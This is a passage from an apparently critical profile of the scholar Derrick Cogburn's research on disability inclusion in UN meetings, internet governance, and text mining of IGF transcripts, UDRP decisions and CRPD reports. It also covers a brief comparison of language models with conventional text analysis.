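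The paper's survey cannot settle the matter either, because the researchers ran it in May 2016, before they had built the platform. The answers about document libraries and web conferences therefore describe members' earlier habits. More than 85% of respondents rated the network as very or extremely effective in influencing the Quito agreement, although the network had only just formed and governments had months of negotiating left. Twenty of the 55 people replied, or 36%, although the paper reports a rate of "close to 50%". One academic wrote back that he had never agreed to join. The researchers also claim in the abstract that the network had important links to epistemic communities, but they found no explicit ones in their analysis.

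In *Beyond Being There, for "All of Us"*, a paper for the following year's Hawaii conference, Cogburn compared web conferencing with remote-presence robots, which were tablets on motorised stands that users steered over the internet. The test took place at a UN meeting on disaster risk in Cancún in May 2017. Of the 66 people who took part remotely, 31 drove a robot. Many of the remote participants were in four groups, in Washington, Dhaka, Suva and a European city that the abstract gives as Geneva and the methods section as Brussels.

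The web conferences were better for formal sessions because they had clearer sound and live captions and worked better with assistive software. The robots were better for everything between sessions, since their drivers could visit stands, chat over coffee and meet the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, which people on the web conference could not do. Other delegates kept stopping the robots for photographs and helping them over cables without asking, and Cogburn notes that disabled people often complain of the same unwanted help.

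The robots' worst failing was that their control page did not work with screen readers. A blind advocate who was due to speak through a robot could not connect on the day, although he had done so in tests. The team had also not brought a $140 video adapter for the web conference, so remote viewers saw the large sessions only from a distance.

Cogburn concluded that the two tools complement each other. That seems reasonable for a trial of this kind, but he did not use random assignment, could not carry out the survey as planned, and relied mostly on observation and interviews. He discloses in the paper that he had served on the accessibility task force for Blackboard Collaborate, the web conferencing software he tested.

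The survey with Trevisan had a much wider reach. In September 2016 they sent a 72-question questionnaire to 973 disability organisations around the world, and 123 organisations in 51 countries completed it, a response rate of about 13%. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents held leadership positions, and 71% said they were disabled.

Only 46.5% of respondents had been to a UN conference, compared with 78.4% for other international conferences, and a third of those who had been to a UN event had gone just once. Three-quarters of those who had never attended one cited a lack of money. Most of the UN meetings respondents mentioned were in New York or Geneva, far from Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Forty per cent found the registration materials not fully accessible. Only 6% rated their most recent UN conference as fully accessible, compared with nearly a quarter for their most recent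 non-UN conference.

| Feature | Share of UN conferences offering it |
|---|---|
| Ramps | 72% |
| Lifts | 62% |
| Sign language interpretation | 59% |
| Closed captions | 41% |
| Material that works with screen readers | 38% |
| Braille material | 24% |
| Remote participation | 7% |

Blind and partially sighted respondents had the worst experience of UN conferences. Respondents with worse eyesight tended to rate the conferences as less accessible (a correlation of −0.625), but the overall number and severity of a person's disabilities had no noteworthy link with the ratings.

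These results are good evidence that money, distance and inaccessible documents keep advocates away, because the complaints are specific and match the earlier interviews. The evidence for the technology is much weaker. Most of the percentages in the table fit a base of 29 people, so the 7% for remote participation probably represents two people. Trevisan and Cogburn also report that 15.6% of those at UN events attended online, and that 40% of these gave a presentation and 80% could ask a question. These figures are consistent with five people out of 32, two of whom presented and four of whom could ask questions. The higher rates of online attendance from Africa and Asia than from Europe or North America must therefore be based on only a few people.

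The 2019 abstract nonetheless calls the answers "strong evidence" of the technology's potential. A revised and longer version, *Technology and accessibility in global governance and human rights* (Trevisan and Cogburn, 2020), calls them only "evidence". The survey was in English only and missed organisations without a website or working e-mail address, so it probably understates the barriers. It also came before the pandemic made online meetings routine.

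Respondents had more experience using technology within their own organisations. About 88% used social media to involve members in international policy work, and 68% rated Facebook as important or extremely important for this. E-mail (79.5%) and face-to-face meetings (81%) scored higher. The few who did not use social media were nearly all in developing countries, and they cited poor internet access and inaccessible websites. Pacific Islanders valued online channels most, probably because their members are spread across many islands.

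### From treaty to national policy

Better access to UN meetings is of limited use if governments ignore what they sign. As Cogburn told D'Amour in 2011, "A nice principle won't change the life of a person on the ground." The IDPP's largest study of the problem is the book *Making Disability Rights Real in Southeast Asia* (Cogburn and Kempin Reuter, 2017), which examines how each ASEAN country has carried out the CRPD. Tina Kempin Reuter, a human rights scholar at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had worked with Cogburn since at least 2011, when they presented a paper on virtual teaching. Cogburn held visiting posts at two Malaysian universities and one in the Philippines between 2014 and 2016.

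The editors worked with a research team for each country, according to the book's description on the bookselling site AbeBooks. Specialists wrote the national chapters, with Meng Ee Wong, May Low and Paula Appelhans covering Singapore and Giang Phan covering Vietnam. Cogburn compared the cases in a separate chapter, and Kempin Reuter discussed the implications for human rights. *Legal Norm Diffusion and CRPD Implementation in ASEAN* (Dinerstein, 2017) covers how legal norms spread from one country to another. The book ends with recommendations for national governments and for ASEAN.

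This design suits the question better than reading the treaty alone, because every country had accepted the same obligations and the authors could compare what each did about them. However, the ten countries, which include Singapore and Laos, differ in wealth, political system and much else, so the comparison can suggest why one did better than another but can hardly prove it.

Cogburn later joined a group at McGill University in Montreal that applied the CRPD to the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How Did Governments Address the Needs of People With Disabilities*, Shikako, Lencucha and colleagues (2023) judged the pandemic policies of 14 countries against the treaty. Policy documents can show whether a government planned for disabled people, but other evidence, such as interviews or service records, is needed to find out whether the help arrived. Cogburn also co-wrote a related study, published the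 same year, of Canada's pandemic policies for disabled children.

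## The Internet Governance Lab, text mining and AI policy

While the Nippon Foundation was still funding the IDPP, Cogburn helped start a second research group at American University, the Internet Governance Lab. His co-founders were Nanette Levinson, his partner in the seminar with South Africa, and Laura DeNardis, who studies the politics of the internet's technical standards. Cogburn's CV gives 2015 as the starting year, but the Lab's *Our Mission* page gives 2016. The Hewlett Foundation supported the Lab with two grants to the three founders, each worth $300,000 over two years, for 2016–17 and 2018–19.

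DeNardis has since moved to Georgetown University, according to her profile there, *Laura DeNardis*. Cogburn and Levinson now direct the Lab, which studies how the design and running of internet technology affect public policy. The Lab describes this work as "in support of a free and open Internet", so it has a political aim as well as an academic one.

Cogburn also connects the Lab with the UNESCO Chair in Transnational Challenges and Governance, which American University has hosted since 2011. In *UNESCO Associate Chair & IGL Director Presents at American University Chair Renewal*, the Lab identifies the holder as Amitav Acharya, an international relations scholar. Cogburn has been an associate chair since 2023, responsible for cyberspace governance. He wrote a chapter on that subject for a book Acharya edited in 2016.

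### NETmundial and two books on internet governance

The Lab began soon after a crisis in internet governance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed that the United States was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Brazil, one of the countries affected, hosted NETmundial, a meeting on the future of internet governance, in São Paulo in April 2014. By Cogburn's account, the Brazilian government appointed him to its High-Level Multistakeholder Committee.

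According to NETmundial's *High-Level Multistakeholder Committee* page, Brazil's communications minister chaired the committee, and twelve governments had ministerial-level seats. Civil society, business, academia and the technical community had three seats each, and the UN Secretary-General appointed two members from international organisations. Non-governmental members thus had as many seats as governments, a much stronger position than civil society had held at WSIS. But the committee's job was to oversee strategy and encourage participation, so equal numbers there do not prove equal influence on the meeting's final statement.

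Cogburn, DeNardis, Levinson and Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, edited *The Turn to Infrastructure in Internet Governance*, which grew out of a 2013 workshop at Georgetown. In the book's introduction, "Governance by Infrastructure," DeNardis and Musiani (2016) note that domain names, addresses and technical protocols have always been instruments of power, and argue that governments and companies increasingly use them for purposes their designers never intended. For example, a government can shut down a site selling counterfeit goods by seizing its domain name, without finding the owner.

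Cogburn wrote the chapter on how internet governance changed after Snowden, *The Multiple Logics of Post-Snowden Restructuring of Internet Governance* (2016). He and Levinson wrote the closing chapter, *The Next "Turn" in Internet Infrastructure Governance* (2016), which returns to the book's main argument about the control of infrastructure.

The same four people edited *Researching Internet Governance* (MIT Press, 2020), a book on how to study the field. Hewlett funding made it free to read online. At the launch, which the Kogod School of Business covered in *Internet Governance = Power*, DeNardis argued that struggles over control of the digital world now affect every important social issue, whether the rules come from engineers, companies or lawmakers. Cogburn's chapter is about text mining and uses the record of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) as its main example.

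### How text mining works

Text mining uses software to find patterns in collections of documents too large to read by hand. The researcher first collects the documents and converts them to plain text, then cleans the text by deleting very common words such as "the" and stray material such as web addresses. The software then counts words and phrases, or groups those that tend to occur together. Finally, the researcher interprets the results, usually by going back to the documents, because a count cannot show whether a speaker was praising a policy or attacking it.

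The simplest methods ignore word order and treat each document as a bag of words. Plain counts favour words that occur everywhere, so Cogburn often uses a weighting known as TF-IDF:

score = times the word occurs in a document × log (all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in every one scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With base-10 logarithms, a word found in only ten documents has its count multiplied by 2. The method therefore picks out words that are frequent in some documents but rare in the rest.

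Cogburn divides text-mining techniques into exploratory and confirmatory. Exploratory work starts without a hypothesis. In topic modelling, for instance, the software finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents, and the researcher decides what subject each set represents. In confirmatory work, the researcher starts with a concept and writes a "dictionary" of phrases that express it, and the software counts how often they occur.

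Cogburn had used such methods for years before the Lab existed. He presented a computer-assisted study of the IGF in 2010, and in 2013 he and A. Wozniak published an analysis of public remarks by US secretaries of state from 1997 to 2011.

### Twelve years of the Internet Governance Forum

In *Analyzing Trends and Topics in Internet Governance and Cybersecurity Debates* (2019), Cogburn analysed 1,020 transcripts from IGF meetings between 2006 and 2017. The transcripts exist largely because disability advocates pressed the organisers to caption the sessions. He wanted to know which subjects dominated, how they changed, and how far the debates covered the Cybersecurity Framework, a 2014 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

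"Human rights" was the top phrase over the whole period by a wide margin, and "freedom of expression" and "developing countries" also ranked high. The first technical phrase, "data protection", came seventh. The individual years look rather different:

| | 2006 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 11 | 61 | 215 |
| Leading technical terms | ICANN, internet protocol versions, international domain names, cybersecurity | Exchange points, mobile internet | Cybersecurity, AI, Internet of Things, blockchain |
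| Leading social terms | Youth, libraries, disabilities | Young people, freedom of expression, climate change, human rights, persons with disabilities | Women, youth |

The appearance of AI and blockchain in the transcripts by 2017 is believable, since both were attracting much more attention generally. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because the early transcripts covered few of the workshops and the later ones many more. About 71% of the transcripts come from the last four meetings, so the "twelve-year" totals mostly reflect 2014 to 2017.

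Cogburn was surprised by how early and prominently disability appeared. He credits the Dynamic Coalition on Accessibility and Disability, a group within the IGF, and its long-time coordinator, Andrea Saks. His explanation is reasonable, and he knows the forum well, but he attributes it to the topic model, which can detect the subject but not who put it on the agenda.

His weakest finding is that the debates clearly reflect the NIST framework. He built a dictionary from the framework's categories, and two of the best represented were "business environment" and "awareness and training". People at an internet conference use such language whether or not they have heard of NIST. Cogburn also points to a rise in two of the framework's five main categories in 2014, the year NIST published it, but the number of transcripts more than doubled that year, from 63 to 138.

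He also acknowledges that the transcripts leave out conversations over coffee and dinner, where much of the forum's business takes place, and that he had not coded the transcripts by speaker or session type. The study therefore cannot show whether civil society was a partner or a pawn in these debates.

To study that question, Cogburn suggests training software to distinguish the language of governments, companies and civil society, and then testing whose language a final document most resembles. He had used this technique on contributions to NETmundial, but he does not give the result in the 2019 paper. The technique would be difficult to apply at the IGF, which produces no negotiated outcome document. Even where such a document exists, similar wording is only a clue to influence, because its drafters may have chosen the same words for their own reasons.

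### Domain-name disputes

In December 2023 Cogburn and two senior research associates at the Lab, Theodore Ochieng and Haiman Wong, published a study of domain-name disputes in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Only one person can own a given domain name, so trademark owners often find that someone else has already registered their trademark as a domain name. Since 1999 ICANN has required registrants to accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a procedure for settling such disputes.

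A trademark owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, and that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name and acquired and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three experts can then cancel the registration or transfer the name. The panel enforces a property right through the internet's naming system without a court order, which is a clear example of the kind of control described in the infrastructure book.

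The study covered 75,590 complaints about 142,423 domain names, from 2000 to June 2023. Its statistics on outcomes included all the complaints. The text mining excluded cases with missing decisions and those not in English, which left 68,218. It counted words, traced citations of earlier cases and sorted the decisions into fifty topics.

Trademark owners won about 91% of the cases that panels decided, a higher share than Milton Mueller, Cogburn's former colleague at Syracuse, had found in 2001. Cases took 63 days on average, although the authors had filing dates from only two of the four organisations in the data. Panels relied heavily on precedent, citing earlier cases 616,379 times. The topic model also detected a rise during the COVID-19 pandemic in phishing, where fraudsters imitate a trusted site to steal information.

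Critics have long argued that trademark interests helped design the system and that it favours them. The authors respond by comparing cases that registrants defended with those they ignored. Registrants did not reply in 68% of cases. Trademark owners won 97% of those cases and 86% of the defended ones. The authors assume that honest registrants are more likely to defend themselves, so they take the gap as some evidence that panels treat good and bad registrants differently.

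The assumption is doubtful, because an honest registrant might miss the twenty-day deadline or decide that a cheap domain name is not worth a legal fight. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that registrants win 13% of defended cases overall, but 19.5% and 24% at the two largest dispute-resolution organisations. These organisations handle most of the cases, so the overall rate should be close to theirs. A higher rate would help the paper's argument, but it still would not show how many decisions were correct.

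Cogburn and his co-authors conclude that the UDRP is a strong international regime, a term he had used since his work on South Africa, because it has settled norms and can take a domain name away from the losing party. They believe that its stability outweighs concerns about unequal representation. This judgement is notable because Cogburn had spent much of his career on unequal representation. Text mining alone cannot support it, since it depends on how much weight one gives to stability and representation. The DNS Research Federation supplied the data and funded the work, as it acknowledges in *Text mining 23 years of UDRP decisions*. Cogburn lists the grant at $24,960.

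### A worked example: governments' reports on disability rights

Governments that have joined the CRPD, the UN's disability rights treaty, must report on how they are carrying it out. In 2025 Cogburn, Ochieng, Keiko Shikako of McGill University and two other colleagues published an analysis of these reports in *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal. They had first presented the work at that year's Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, according to Kogod School of Business' *Uncovering Policy Priorities for Disability Inclusion*.

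The team downloaded all 179 reports then in the UN human rights office's database and removed nine that were not in English. They also deleted 248 very common words, including "disability", "person" and "article", which would otherwise have dominated the results.

The simple word counts revealed little. The most frequent remaining word was "regional", which the team took as a sign of regional approaches to disability, although governments may also use it for regions within their own countries. TF-IDF produced mainly country names, because each government mentions its own country constantly and most others rarely. The topic model was only moderately coherent, and three of its ten topics came from multilingual documents that the team should have removed.

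The dictionary was more useful. Its 628 phrases, drawn from the treaty, covered all fifty articles. Article 8, on raising awareness, was the most prominent in the reports, followed by Article 23, on home and family life. The right to life and personal mobility were among the least prominent in all four income groups. Equal recognition before the law was in the top ten for every group except low-income countries. The paper describes this as its "absence" there, which goes too far, since those governments may discuss the subject but give more space to ten others.

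The team used a second dictionary, with 46 phrases, to compare the medical model of disability, which treats it as a defect to cure, with the rights-based model, which focuses on the barriers that society creates. Rights-based language made up 64% of the matches, and the team concluded that governments had shifted towards it. But a single figure for all years cannot show a shift, and the team could have compared early reports with late ones because it had recorded the year of each. Governments also write these reports for the committee that monitors the treaty, so they have good reason to use the treaty's language whatever they do at home.

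The authors then asked similar questions of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They gave a sample of 20 reports to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a similar way, and loaded 50 reports into NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about documents. The models were supposed to base their answers on these reports, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

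The models produced readable summaries, linked organisations to their countries and required no programming. Gemini also identified the contrast between the medical model of disability and newer ideas. The authors checked the answers against the conventional analysis and found that the models relied too much on the opening sections of reports and on the treaty's first five articles, and missed the prominence of Article 23.

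This was a sensible but loose check. The conventional software had processed 170 reports and Gemini only 20, so some of the differences may come from the choice of documents. The paper mentions a "sanity check" by expert readers but does not score either method against answers prepared by people. It also lists the same five organisations in the same order for Gemini and GPT-4o, which may be an editing mistake.

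The authors concluded that conventional text mining was still better, but that the two methods worked well together. They expected language models to improve, probably by analysing each document in full instead of relying on its opening sections. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models. The advice to check a model's answers against a simpler, more transparent method is still useful.

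The team later built the approach into the CRPD dashboard that Cogburn launched at the UN in June 2026, and into a linked iPhone app. He said they would "put powerful analytical tools into the hands of community advocates", as quoted in American University's *SIS Professor Launches AI-Powered Disability Rights Dashboard at the United Nations* (2026). The dashboard's figure of 170 countries matches the article's 170 reports, but some of those were follow-up reports from the same country, so the true number of countries may be lower. Because governments wrote the reports, advocates can use the dashboard to find what a government has left out, but they need other evidence to judge whether it has kept its promises. In the 2025 article, the team planned to add the UN committee's own reports and alternative reports, which would help.

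### AI as a subject of policy

Cogburn mostly uses AI as a research tool, but since 2024 he has also organised research on AI policy. That year the Hawaii conference approved a track on "AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Inclusion" he had designed with Wong and Ochieng for its January 2025 meeting. According to the Internet Governance Lab's *AI Safety Through Text Analytics HICCS-58 Minitrack Approved*, the three wanted large-scale text analysis of subjects such as frameworks for managing AI risk, approaches to fairness, and ways to explain AI decisions. The Lab also announced that Cogburn would contribute to NIST's new AI safety consortium, but gave no details of his role. In May 2024 he was waiting for a decision on a $200,000 proposal to the Internet Society Foundation on the same three themes as the conference track.

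On 6 January 2026 Cogburn, Wong and Tahir Ekin led a half-day tutorial at the Hawaii conference, using public comments that the US government had collected in 2025 on reforming AI regulation. According to the Internet Governance Lab's *IGL Demonstrates Text Analytics and AI Tutorial for Internet Governance at HICSS-59*, participants received the data and starter code and learned to look for patterns in regulatory priorities and in the influence of different groups. The Lab reports no findings about the comments. Such an analysis could show what companies and advocacy groups asked for, but measuring their influence would also require comparing those requests with what the government then did.

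Cogburn has a smaller role in the Institute for Applied Artificial Intelligence, which the Kogod School of Business set up in 2025. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology, directs the institute. Kogod's *The Most Consequential AI transformation in Business Education* lists Cogburn as one of its affiliate faculty fellows.

His public statements on AI are mostly about its uses. According to the Internet Governance Lab's summary of the event for the UNESCO Chair's renewal, he suggested that AI and text mining could help countries manage cyber threats together and make global governance more inclusive. The Lab announced that he would speak on a UNESCO panel on AI and education in November 2025 about using AI to analyse how countries carry out the CRPD (Internet Governance Lab's *AI for Digital Education* (2025)). Discussing the 2025 article, he told Kogod that such tools could help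 where governments or organisations "may lack the resources to process voluminous data".

There is little record of his views on how AI itself should be governed. In these statements he takes no position on whether governments should license powerful AI systems, who should pay for the harm they cause, or which international body should set the rules. His closest comments are about internet governance in general. At the 2020 book launch, he said his greatest fear was that governments and institutions would shut civil society out again after two decades of progress, and his hope was that "the technology we have enables people to participate online from anywhere in the world". He may well want the same broad participation in AI policy, but that is an inference from his earlier work.
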